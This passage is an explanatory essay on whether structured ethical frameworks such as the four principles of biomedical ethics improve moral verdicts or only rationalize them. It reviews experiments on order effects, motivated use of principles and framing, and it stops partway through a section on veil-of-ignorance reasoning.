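# Do structured ethical frameworks improve decisions or rationalize conclusions already reached?

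## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A structured ethical framework is a fixed set of principles, questions or steps that a decision-maker must go through before or while reaching a moral verdict. Hospital ethics committees use frameworks in disputes about treatment, companies write them into codes of conduct, and governments require impact assessments, which are documented reviews of the likely effects of a system or project. AI developers put frameworks into the prompts they give language models. People who adopt frameworks generally expect them to improve decisions, but sceptics suspect that most users decide first and then use the framework to justify their decision.

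A verdict is the judgment or choice someone reaches, as distinct from the reasons they give for it. A framework changes verdicts if people who use it decide differently from comparable people who don't. Such a change can make verdicts worse, so it is an improvement only if it brings them closer to a standard set independently of the framework, such as a known right answer, a patient's wishes, or consistency across like cases. Rationalization is giving reasons for a verdict that those reasons did not produce.

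### Three frameworks

The most widely taught framework in medical ethics is the four principles, which the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced in 1979. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes them as duties. Respect for autonomy means letting people decide without controlling constraints, giving them information, and making sure they understand it. Beneficence means preventing harm, doing good, and weighing an action's possible benefits against its possible harms. Non-maleficence means not inflicting harm. Justice mostly concerns the distribution of health care resources. Lysdahl, Oortwijn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* that each principle binds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation.

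Applying the four principles to a decision takes two further steps, which *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) explains with Beauchamp and Childress's own examples. Specification narrows a principle until it tells someone what to do. "Respect autonomy" is little help with a patient who can no longer make decisions, so the user narrows it to following the advance directive (instructions about future care) that the patient made while competent. Balancing settles conflicts between principles. Suppose a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another day, and whether a colleague could cover for her. She stays if the patient would probably die without her.

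Hardly anyone will disagree about the library, but the four principles don't specify how much weight a physician should give each consideration, and in a hard case that is the whole dispute. The philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that no moral theory ties the principles together, so they provide no unified guide to action. Raanan Gillon, who defends the principles, considers the lack of a ranking a major advantage. Braus also points out that Beauchamp is inconsistent, sometimes treating the principles as flexible and incomplete and sometimes saying they require a physician to give a child a life-saving transfusion over the objections of a Jehovah's Witness parent. *Ethics of Vaccination in Childhood* leans toward the modest reading, in which the principles are a procedure for giving decisions a reasonable degree of justification. If that is their only purpose, they haven't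 failed when the decision stays the same.

A stakeholder checklist starts from people instead of values. One example is the Socratic approach, a list of questions used in health technology assessment (the "HTA" of Lysdahl's title), which reviews the medical, social, economic and ethical issues around a treatment or device. The list makes assessors identify everyone involved and their interests. For example, an assessor of cochlear implants for deaf children who thinks only about doctor and patient sees a remedy for a medical condition, and may miss that the implants can also look like a threat to sign language as the natural language of the Deaf community. Lysdahl and colleagues judge that the four principles tend to leave such parties out. The Socratic approach includes them, but the researchers think it does less to resolve the conflicts it uncovers.

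A scored matrix goes furthest toward producing an answer. The user lists the options, scores each one against the same criteria, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. (Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which intelligence agencies teach, is also a matrix, though its users score evidence against hypotheses.)

### One matrix, two winners

Suppose a hospital team has to decide where an elderly patient goes after a bad fall. Option A is home, where she wants to be. Option B is a nursing facility, where she would be safer. The team scores both options from 1 to 5 on each of the four principles.

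| Option | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Total, equal weights | Total, autonomy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| B: facility | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 15 |

With equal weights, the facility wins by 13 to 12. If autonomy counts twice, home wins by 17 to 15. More generally, if autonomy has weight *w* and the other principles have weight 1, home (A) scores 5*w* + 7 and the facility (B) scores 2*w* + 11, so home wins whenever *w* is above 4/3. Many sensible people think autonomy matters somewhat more than the other principles, and that is enough to send the patient home.

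Equal weights aren't neutral either. Beneficence and non-maleficence overlap a lot, and a team could fairly merge them into one criterion called welfare. Then A has 5, 2 and 3, B has 2, 4 and 3, and A wins by 10 to 9 with every weight equal. So whoever draws up the criteria can choose the winner, as can whoever sets the weights after seeing the scores, and the finished sheet will look just like an honest team's.

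No set of weights could make an option win if it scored worse on all four principles. A team that fixes its criteria and weights before scoring also loses most of its ability to steer the result, though someone could still add two points to one of A's scores.

People sometimes change how much weight they give a criterion depending on whom it favors. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe an experiment in which Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) asked participants to evaluate college applicants and then rank the admission criteria by importance. Some applicants had high standardized test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who rated high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores as more important when a Black applicant had low test scores, and the school record as more important when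 a Black applicant had a mediocre one. Low-prejudice participants didn't do this.

People can also choose their standards of evidence to suit a conclusion. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, describes a study by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) of future parents who believed that home care was better for children but planned to use day care. These parents read about research that used two different methods, and they favored whichever method suggested that day care did no harm. To guard against this, Ebersole (2019) ran a later version that asked some participants which method was more valid before they saw any results. An ethics committee could similarly set its weights before it sees which option they favor.

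### Which comes first, the reasons or the verdict?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis use a stricter definition of rationalization. On their account, a person rationalizes when something that is no evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes them favor it and then biases their search for reasons. In their example, Dana gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She justifies keeping it by telling herself that the newspaper seller is a fool, that he has sold her wet newspapers, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. She would have called it plainly wrong if someone else had kept the money. Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion isn't always a fault, though. Someone who hears that an ice cream manufacturers' group has found that ice cream prolongs life has good grounds to look for a flaw.

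They offer two counterfactual tests. The first is whether Dana would be about as confident without her reasons. The second is whether the same reasons would still satisfy her if she didn't want to keep the money. If the answers are yes and no, she was probably rationalizing. The tests aren't conclusive, because even strongly motivated people sometimes give up a conclusion when they can't find a halfway plausible argument for it, and a rationalizer sometimes finds a good one.

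The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the best-known pessimistic answer to the question of how much moral reasoning is like Dana's. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a moral judgment usually starts as an intuition, a sense of good or bad that appears suddenly, without any awareness of having weighed anything. Reasoning is slow and deliberate, and it mostly comes afterwards, when somebody asks for an explanation. The reasoner then behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than the judge pictured in older theories.

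Haidt opens with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this is wrong. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception, and they bring up emotional damage, though the story rules it out. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. Researchers still dispute how to interpret these interviews, and a story built to exclude every good reason is an unusual moral problem. Haidt's point about causation is more useful here. Turiel and colleagues had found that opponents of abortion generally think life begins at conception, and treated that belief as a source of their opposition. Haidt replied that people could just as well hold the belief because they oppose abortion. Similarly, when the reasons on a completed ethics form agree perfectly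 with its conclusion, the person may have reached the conclusion first and chosen the reasons to fit.

Reasoning has a larger role in Haidt's model than the model's reputation suggests. Haidt allows that the reasons people give aloud can trigger new intuitions in others, and that friends' judgments directly influence one's own. He also allows that, more rarely, a person reasoning alone can override a weak intuition by logic, or form a competing intuition by imagining someone else's position. A framework that a committee works through aloud, or a checklist that makes a surgeon picture the family's situation, could therefore change verdicts even if Haidt's model is almost entirely right. He also meant the model to describe how people judge, not how they ought to.

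The main rival view is that deliberation can overrule an intuition. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, built the case largely from experiments on stereotypes and first impressions. In one of them, Thompson and colleagues (1994) primed participants with personality traits and then had them form an impression of someone. Participants with no special motive to be accurate read the primed traits into that person. Those with such a motive resisted, but only if they weren't also rehearsing digits. Rehearsing digits interferes with effortful thinking but not with automatic thinking, so effortful thinking must have made the correction. Fine adds that a quick judgment may itself be the product of earlier reasoning that has become automatic. Most of these experiments concern impressions of people, so they bear only indirectly on judgments about what to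 do.

In his dual-process model, the psychologist Joshua Greene makes the bolder claim that automatic responses favor rights and duties (don't push a man in front of a trolley, even to save five others), while deliberation favors whatever has the best outcome. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants in which experimenters encouraged or hindered deliberation, for example with time pressure or a memory task. The pooled effect on verdicts was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). Small studies with contrary results also seemed to be missing from the published record, and one correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (2026) likewise describes the link between deliberation and outcome-based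 verdicts as inconsistently replicated.

That counts against Greene's model but is weak evidence about frameworks, because most of these manipulations changed how much people could think without giving them anything in particular to think about. What people think about does seem to matter. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, ran three experiments comparing people who thought about reasons with people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. Thinking about reasons made judgments more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how long people took, and had no reproducible effect on sensitivity to consequences. So thinking about reasons can shift moral judgments, in this case toward the rule-following that Greene's model attributes to gut reactions. These results don't show whether the new judgments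 were better.

### Four questions to put to every study

To test whether a framework changes verdicts, a study needs to compare people who use it with similar people who decide similar cases without it, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random. A hospital that adopts a framework and reports that its committee is pleased with the results has not shown whether the framework changed any verdicts. Even a difference between the groups may mean little, since Haidt cites evidence that making people search for the reasons behind their attitudes can change those attitudes temporarily.

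If verdicts did differ, the next question is whether they moved toward a standard that comes from outside the framework. A course on the four principles, for example, should not be graded by how often its graduates mention those principles, because that measures little more than attendance.

One test for rationalization is whether an irrelevant factor shifts both the verdict and the principle cited for it. A factor is irrelevant if it shouldn't matter by the decision-maker's own standards, and the standard example is the order of cases. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* defines an order effect as people judging the same scenario differently depending on where it comes in a sequence. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants ruled on two applications, one involving MS and the other depression. They generally found the MS application acceptable when it came first and tended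 to refuse it when it came second. A shift in the verdict alone shows that the verdict was unstable. If the cited principle shifts too, people probably chose it to fit the verdict, as the prejudiced raters did with admission criteria.

Order effects need careful interpretation because they may reflect an effort to be consistent. Someone who has just refused the depression application may refuse the MS one to treat like cases alike. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell cite order-effect studies as evidence that people revise their moral opinions for the sake of consistency.

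Researchers can turn the test of Dana's confidence into an experiment by removing the reason for a verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. They can tell participants that the risk they cited doesn't exist, or delete a step from a language model's written reasoning. An unchanged answer raises the suspicion of rationalization, though it may rest on other good reasons that nobody had mentioned. When researchers can't remove a reason, they can check whether it predicts the verdict, as Page did with the weight people give each of the four principles.

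### What would count as better

Improvement is the hardest of these to measure. An ethics committee may never find out that it reasoned badly, as an engineer eventually would with a bridge. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give this lack of outside correction as one reason why moral questions are so prone to rationalization. Researchers therefore rely on substitute measures of improvement.

One alternative is to test a framework on tasks with known right answers. This gives a firm standard, but the questions are then usually factual, and a framework that helps people get facts right may not help them weigh a patient's freedom against her safety.

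Hospital researchers can instead compare the treatment with the patient's own wishes. This measure is much closer to ethics, but it assumes from the start that autonomy takes priority. For the elderly patient above, home would count as the right answer before anyone had scored anything. The measure also doesn't cover what a hospital owes its other patients, and wishes can change or go unrecorded.

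Researchers can measure consistency across like cases without knowing the right answer. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, as when a committee sends every patient to a nursing facility regardless of need. Someone must also decide which cases are alike, and people often disagree about that.

Agreement with experts is a convenient standard but probably the weakest of these. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that neither academic intelligence nor philosophical expertise protects people against rationalizing, and that both might make it worse. If the experts learned their ethics from the framework being tested, treating their agreement as evidence for it is close to circular. Because the standards fail in different ways, there would be decent evidence that a framework helps if it moved verdicts toward two or three of them at once.

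### Benefits without a change of verdict

Someone who accepts that a framework leaves verdicts unchanged can still want to use it. Lysdahl and colleagues expect ethical analysis to make decisions about health technologies more informed and accountable, and they value transparent reporting. These expectations are reasonable, but the researchers based their ratings of six approaches on the literature and their own experience, and did not compare decisions made with and without each approach.

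The claim that frameworks help people notice issues is the easiest to test. Researchers could give similar groups the same case, with or without a checklist. Judges who don't know which groups had the checklist could then count the serious issues each group raises. Lysdahl and colleagues cite a survey that shows room for improvement. Of 223 health technology assessments from 2003 to 2006, only 5% considered ethical, social and organizational issues as well as clinical and economic ones. A longer list of issues proves little by itself, so researchers should also check whether anyone acts on it, for example by adding a safeguard or telling the family about a risk.

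A written record is useful if a later reader can use it to catch a mistake or to decide the next case in the same way. To test this, researchers could give some outsiders the framework's paperwork and others ordinary notes, then compare how many errors each group finds and how well it predicts the committee's next decision. Rationalization does damage here even if it leaves the decision unchanged, because a reviewer who checks reasons that did not produce the decision may be wrongly reassured.

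If people outside the process used the documents to challenge decisions and sometimes won, that would be evidence that a framework improves accountability. Researchers could count appeals, reversals and withdrawn approvals before and after an institution adopts a framework, and compare the change with that at similar institutions that have not adopted one.

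## Experiments on whether principles drive moral verdicts

If principles drive verdicts, people who care a lot about a principle should decide differently from people who don't, at least in cases where that principle matters. The principle someone cites should also stay the same when only an irrelevant factor changes. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly without giving anyone a framework to work through. Their results are therefore evidence about the principles people bring to a framework, and only indirectly about frameworks.

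### Do general priorities predict verdicts?

In *The four principles*, Page (2012) asked 94 first-year psychology students in Queensland to judge four medical dilemmas: IVF, a doctor's right to confidentiality when he might harm future patients, a patient who wants to end their life, and a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. Students rated how ethical the action in each dilemma was, from 1 to 7, and said whether they would do the same. Page then measured how much each student valued six principles. These were the standard four plus confidentiality and truth-telling, which Beauchamp and Childress treat as parts of autonomy.

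To get the weights, Page used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several criteria. Each student compared all 15 pairs of principles, choosing the more important one in each pair and rating how much more important it was on a scale up to 9. Suppose a student compares just three principles. She rates non-maleficence twice as important as autonomy and four times as important as justice, and autonomy twice as important as justice. Each of her answers goes into a grid, and its reciprocal goes into the mirror-image cell.

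| | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1 | 2 | 4 | .57 |
| Autonomy | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | .29 |
| Justice | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | .14 |

Dividing each number by its column total and averaging along the rows gives the weights. (The full method uses the grid's principal eigenvector, which gives the same answer when the comparisons fit together perfectly, as these do.)

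Now suppose she still rates non-maleficence at twice autonomy and autonomy at twice justice, but rates justice at twice non-maleficence. Her preferences go in a circle, and the method gives each principle a weight of one third, as if she had no preferences. Saaty's consistency ratio detects this. With *n* principles, a perfectly consistent grid has a largest eigenvalue of *n*, and contradictions raise it. To get the ratio, the excess is divided by *n* − 1, and the result is divided by the average for grids filled in at random. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and 1 means the answers are as inconsistent as random ones are on average. The circular grid has an eigenvalue of 3.5 and a ratio above .4, while Saaty recommends staying below .10.

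Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at .25. Justice, autonomy and confidentiality each averaged .16, beneficence .15 and truth-telling .12. The highest weight was about one and a half times the next highest, although Page describes it as twice any other. Students differed a lot. One gave non-maleficence .48 and confidentiality .02, while another gave non-maleficence .07 and confidentiality .47.

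The weights students gave the principles did not predict how they judged the dilemmas. The 24 correlations between the six weights and the judgments of the four dilemmas ranged from −.17 to .12, and none was statistically significant. Students who put a high weight on confidentiality judged the confidentiality case much like everyone else (r = .07). In the transfusion case, which sets the child's interests against the parents' right to decide, the correlation was .06 for beneficence and −.01 for autonomy. The weights also did not predict what students said they would do themselves.

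With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant, so Page could easily have missed a weak link. Noise is a bigger concern, because the students' average consistency ratio was .32, more than three times the recommended limit. Page found that removing the most inconsistent students didn't change the average weights, which suggests the averages are reliable. But the correlations depend on each individual's weights, and random error in those would hide a real relationship. Page also blames the limited variance in the weights, which have to add up to 1. That seems less serious, since individual students' weights differed widely.

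The participants were also students, not clinicians experienced in applying the principles. *Professional and personal hierarchies of ethical principles* (Landau and Osmo, 2003) helps a little with this limitation because it surveyed working social workers in Israel. In Page's summary, 45% of them ranked protection of life first among twelve principles, but respondents agreed little on the rest of the ranking. They also weighted the principles differently from case to case, depending on the details.

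A defender of the four principles would expect these results, because the principles were always supposed to be balanced within each case. A physician can care about autonomy in general without favoring it for every patient. On this view, Page tested a claim that Beauchamp and Childress never made. She accepts that a situation may "re-weight" the principles, but she thinks the main thing missing is a model of how people use principles when they decide.

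There is evidence that narrower rules are more closely related to moral verdicts. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found that people's agreement with rules against causing harm was related to their judgments of dilemmas involving such harm. A rule like "never kill an innocent person" answers a trolley problem directly, while "non-maleficence" needs a lot of interpretation first. But Bartels measured people's agreement with the rules without manipulating it, so some people may have agreed with a rule because of how they felt about such cases.

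In *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014) asked 317 students and professionals to rate 14 values relevant to medicine. On several measures, participants considered the values behind the four principles less moral than others. Christen and colleagues suggest that the principles serve mainly as tools for deliberate justification. That would fit Page's results, but ratings of values in the abstract can't show how people use the principles when making a decision.

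When the weights depend on the case, people may choose them to fit a verdict they have already reached, which was also the problem with the hospital team's matrix. To test this, researchers have to change something that shouldn't matter and see what else changes.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, who ought to be unusually hard to sway, and to two comparison groups. One pair came from the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path.

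People's verdicts about Push mostly stay the same whichever case they see first, but their verdicts about Switch depend more on the order. Many people who condemn the push first then condemn the switch as well. Those who see Switch first tend to accept it and then condemn the push anyway. As a result, more people rate the two acts as morally equivalent when they see Push first.

| Respondents who rated the two acts the same | Switch first | Push first |
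|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialize or claim competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The last row covers only 91 people, so it isn't good evidence that ethicists are worse than anyone else, but it also doesn't suggest that they are better.

At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why someone might flip the switch but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012) reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap grew when the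 researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether a drunk driver is more blameworthy for hitting a girl than for hitting a tree. When both pairs were ordered to make the acts seem different, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were ordered the other way. Among the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

By then all the philosophers had seen all the cases, so they had the same evidence and differed only in the order they had seen it. Schwitzgebel takes this to mean that philosophical skill in such cases consists largely of picking principles to rationalize verdicts that have the same causes as everybody else's.

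The philosopher Regina Rini found the result puzzling. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, he wouldn't need to work out an answer, because he has been giving the same one for decades. Experts who have already thought about trolleys should likewise just report their old opinions, and the order shouldn't matter. Perhaps the affected philosophers were those with no settled view. (*Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* objects that Rini offered no evidence for her premises.)

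A larger follow-up tested her suggestion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked participants whether they already knew the cases, considered themselves experts on them, and had held a stable opinion beforehand. They also told a random half to consider the moral dimensions of each case, the arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond to a different version or description of the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

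Switch was rated 3.2 out of 7 for badness on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. For Push the difference was only 0.18. The share who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24% to 45% when Push came first. Philosophers showed order effects of about the same size as other academics, and the study was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between the groups. Philosophers who claimed familiarity, expertise or a stable opinion were no less affected by order. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two acts the same rose from 26% to 56% when Push came first, compared with 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers, though the difference between these groups wasn't statistically reliable. Rini has replied that people may be reluctant to call their own professional opinions unstable, which makes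 the answers about stability hard to interpret.

The instructions to reflect, which amount to a short checklist, are the closest thing in these experiments to a structured ethical framework. Participants given them spent about twice as long on each trolley case, and only 39% rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases influenced them just as much as the others. The checklist changed verdicts, but there was no sign that it improved them, at least in consistency.

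The finding about principles held up less well. In the follow-up, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, compared with 62% and 46% in the original. The 95% confidence interval rules out a gap close to the original 16 points. The researchers had also dropped the drunk-driver cases, told half the participants to reflect, and put a different set of problems between the trolley cases and the question about principles, and these changes might matter. The condition most like the original included only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research, which is too few to settle the question. Still, anyone citing the original result as established should mention that the same researchers couldn't reproduce it.

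Two other shifts did appear. Some participants saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim into the boxcar's path. Both versions use the victim as a means, so the Doctrine of the Double Effect treats them alike. Yet 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after Push and only 50% after Drop. They seem to have disliked the pushing and then endorsed a respectable principle that happened to separate Push from Switch. For philosophers the gap was smaller (63% and 57%) and could easily be chance. Philosophers shifted instead on a principle about harming people face to face. After Drop, 32% called such harm morally better than impersonal harm, compared with 22% after Push. Because the study tested several principles and manipulations on two groups, these few scattered positive results are only suggestive.

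Other researchers have found similar instability in verdicts. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci found that people no longer thought it permissible to divert the trolley if they had first considered a version involving self-sacrifice. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it or watching someone else do it. The effect was about as strong as in other people but went in the opposite direction. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a Daily Nous guest post about a later study of moral philosophers, suggests only that philosophers might turn out to be better at resisting particular irrelevant factors in particular circumstances.

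### Choosing a principle by whose life is at stake

People have no stake in the order of cases, but they often want a particular conclusion. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose principles to reach the conclusion they want. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm one person for a greater good. Race and nationality were each judged irrelevant by 87% of the students, and liberals and conservatives didn't reliably disagree.

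The researchers then gave 88 students a trolley story. Half read about throwing Tyrone Payton in front of the trolley to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. The other half read about throwing Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students said whether the act was justified and moral, and rated general statements, including one that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. More liberal students endorsed sacrifice for the greater good more strongly when Chip was the victim. More conservative students showed no reliable difference.

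The orchestras complicate this design because they change the race of the people saved as well as the victim's. A second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, replaced them with an overcrowded lifeboat and changed only the name of the injured man to be thrown overboard. Liberals again favored the sacrifice more when he was named Chip. Of the members of the public, 92% said they would have answered the same way if he had been of another race.

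The researchers also tested whether the liberals were applying a principle that past injustice gives a Black victim a stronger claim to protection. If they were, they should have been willing to treat the two men differently when they saw both. The researchers gave 38 students both trolley stories on separate pages, half starting with Tyrone and half with Chip, and told them not to turn back. The answers to the two stories correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 students gave identical scores. Liberals who started with Tyrone rejected the sacrifice in both stories, while those who started with Chip were more willing to accept the sacrifice in both. All the students wrote that race shouldn't count.

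So once people had taken a position, it carried over almost perfectly to the next case. The experiment can't show whether people were applying a principle they now believed in or repeating their answers to avoid looking inconsistent (or racist). If they were applying a principle, then principles do drive some verdicts, from the second case onward.

The evidence that the first verdict was biased is weaker here than it looks. The reported statistics have 68 degrees of freedom for error, too many for 38 people unless the analysis treats each person's two answers as separate observations. Since those answers were nearly identical, that roughly doubles the apparent evidence. A correct analysis would probably put the p-value for the bias somewhere above .1, rather than the reported .032. The carry-over doesn't depend on this p-value.

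In one study, 144 students responded to a scenario about an attack in Iraq that killed civilians as a foreseen side effect. Conservatives endorsed greater-good reasoning more when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians, while liberals showed no reliable difference. But the attackers differed between the two versions as well as the victims, so someone who thought the American campaign was legitimate and the insurgency wasn't could give different answers without caring about the victims' nationality.

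In a last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism before reading about the attacks. The patriotism group was more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths. This experiment deserves little weight, however. The interaction was borderline significant (p = .05), and the procedure follows a 1996 study by John Bargh and colleagues that Leiter Reports (2015), a philosophy blog, uses as an example of the replication problems in research on such subtle cues.

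The results go in the same direction across different stories and both political camps, but the pattern is fragile because the samples are small and the key p-values mostly fall between .03 and .05. Uhlmann and his colleagues also averaged the verdicts on the case and the ratings of general principles into one score. A shift in that score could come mostly from the verdicts, with little change in the principles, but the claim about motivated principles requires both to change.

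### How large framing effects usually are

The best estimate of how much irrelevant differences in presentation change moral verdicts comes from related research that describes the same outcome as either lives saved or lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

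If half of all people approve of an option under one wording, an effect of 0.50 means that about 69% would approve under the other, and an effect of 0.22 means that about 59% would. Even the smaller effect would be enough to change the decision of a closely divided committee. The effect did not vary significantly with whether lives were at stake, whether participants were students, or whether they took part online.

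McDonald and colleagues did not pool studies of order or of victims' names, so their figure is only a rough comparison for those. It applies directly to another part of the 2015 experiment, in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. When the options mentioned how many would be saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of other academics took the gamble. When the same options mentioned how many would die, 79% of philosophers and 83% of other academics did. Converted to the same scale as McDonald and colleagues' figure, the philosophers' effect is about 1.1, more than twice the uncorrected average. Reflection didn't shrink this effect either. Reyna and colleagues found that intelligence analysts were more prone to it than college students.

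Some psychologists doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then matter just as much in the second problem people see. Instead, answers to the second problem moved toward those given under the opposite wording, as if the first problem had served as an anchor. Experts on framing should also know that the numbers are meant to be exact, but they did no better.

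Researchers also disagree about what can be inferred about individuals from such averages. Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded from earlier studies that about 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes. McDonald and colleagues object that a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups could arise even if framing affected more than one person in five, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. To find out who is susceptible, researchers need to show the same people both versions, and only 19 of the articles did that.

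### Is adjusting the principle a mistake?

Many moral philosophers would say that the people in these experiments were doing ethics properly. In the method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person moves back and forth between principles and judgments about cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. The person doesn't have to start with a principle. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2012 post, a reader named Jeremy Pierce asked how rationalizing after the fact differs from discovering the principle that underlies one's judgments, and complained that Schwitzgebel was treating the proper method of ethics as a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle someone adopts after the fact may well be true, but he worried that the verdicts it was adopted to support depended on something the philosophers themselves would refuse to count as a reason.

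The reply works well for Page's students and for the Israeli social workers. If details of a case legitimately change how much confidentiality matters, general weights shouldn't predict verdicts, and people who revise their weights are following the method. The reply also explains part of the philosophers' results. Those who saw Push and those who saw Drop had considered different cases, so they could reasonably reach different views about harming someone face to face. A person who sees Push and then thinks harder about Switch may also have learned something. Horne and Livengood argue that order effects in general may reflect learning when a judgment changes partway through a sequence.

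However, learning is a poor explanation for experts who already know both cases. It also can't explain why order would still matter once everyone has seen all the cases. The 2012 result on the Doctrine of the Double Effect seemed to show that it does, but that result failed to replicate, so a defender may not need to account for it. If they did, they could say that reflective equilibrium allows more than one stable set of views, and that the one people reach may depend on where they start. This is coherent, but it means accepting that a philosopher's considered view of killing might depend on the order of cases in a questionnaire.

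A better defense is that Rawls's method starts from considered judgments, and people form few of those in a minute on an online survey. Philosophers usually meet these cases inside an argument and have time to return to them. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual method of ethics on related grounds, arguing from what expertise with thought experiments requires. The instructions to reflect were a weak test of this idea. But philosophers who reported having settled views before the survey had presumably already considered the cases, and the order of the cases affected their judgments too.

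The reply does not cover the non-philosophers who endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect more often after Push than after Drop, because the doctrine doesn't distinguish those cases. It also doesn't cover verdicts that change with the words "saved" and "die", unless the words convey different information. It fails for the Chip and Tyrone cases too, because the participants had themselves ruled out race as a reason, so a principle they adopted because of the victim's name is rationalization on any definition used so far.

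The carry-over in that experiment also shows a weakness in using consistency to measure improvement. Each student treated Chip and Tyrone almost exactly alike, so checking one student's two answers would have revealed nothing wrong. The bias showed up only in comparisons between students who had started with different men. A hospital committee that follows its own precedents could have the same problem if it chose a principle to suit its first patient and then applied it to every later one. Auditing the committee's files for consistency wouldn't reveal the bias, but it might show up if two separate groups judged the first case, with the patient's name changed for one of them.

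## Reasoning exercises that changed verdicts or conduct

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to reflect but mostly let them choose what to reflect on. Researchers who gave people something more specific to think about have had more success. In two lines of experiments, some people judged or acted against their own interests or habits. That is hard to explain as rationalization, since people who rationalize usually reach the conclusion they wanted.

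### Deciding without knowing who you are

John Rawls proposed judging the principles that govern a society by whether self-interested people would choose them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, health, race or sex. Not knowing these things would prevent them from favoring their own group.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this into a two-stage exercise for individual dilemmas, including the footbridge case, which is essentially the same as Push. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people involved, which gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living if the decision-maker pushed and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. They said what they would want from a purely selfish point of view, then judged the ordinary dilemma. They were more likely to approve of pushing than a control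 group that saw only the ordinary dilemma.

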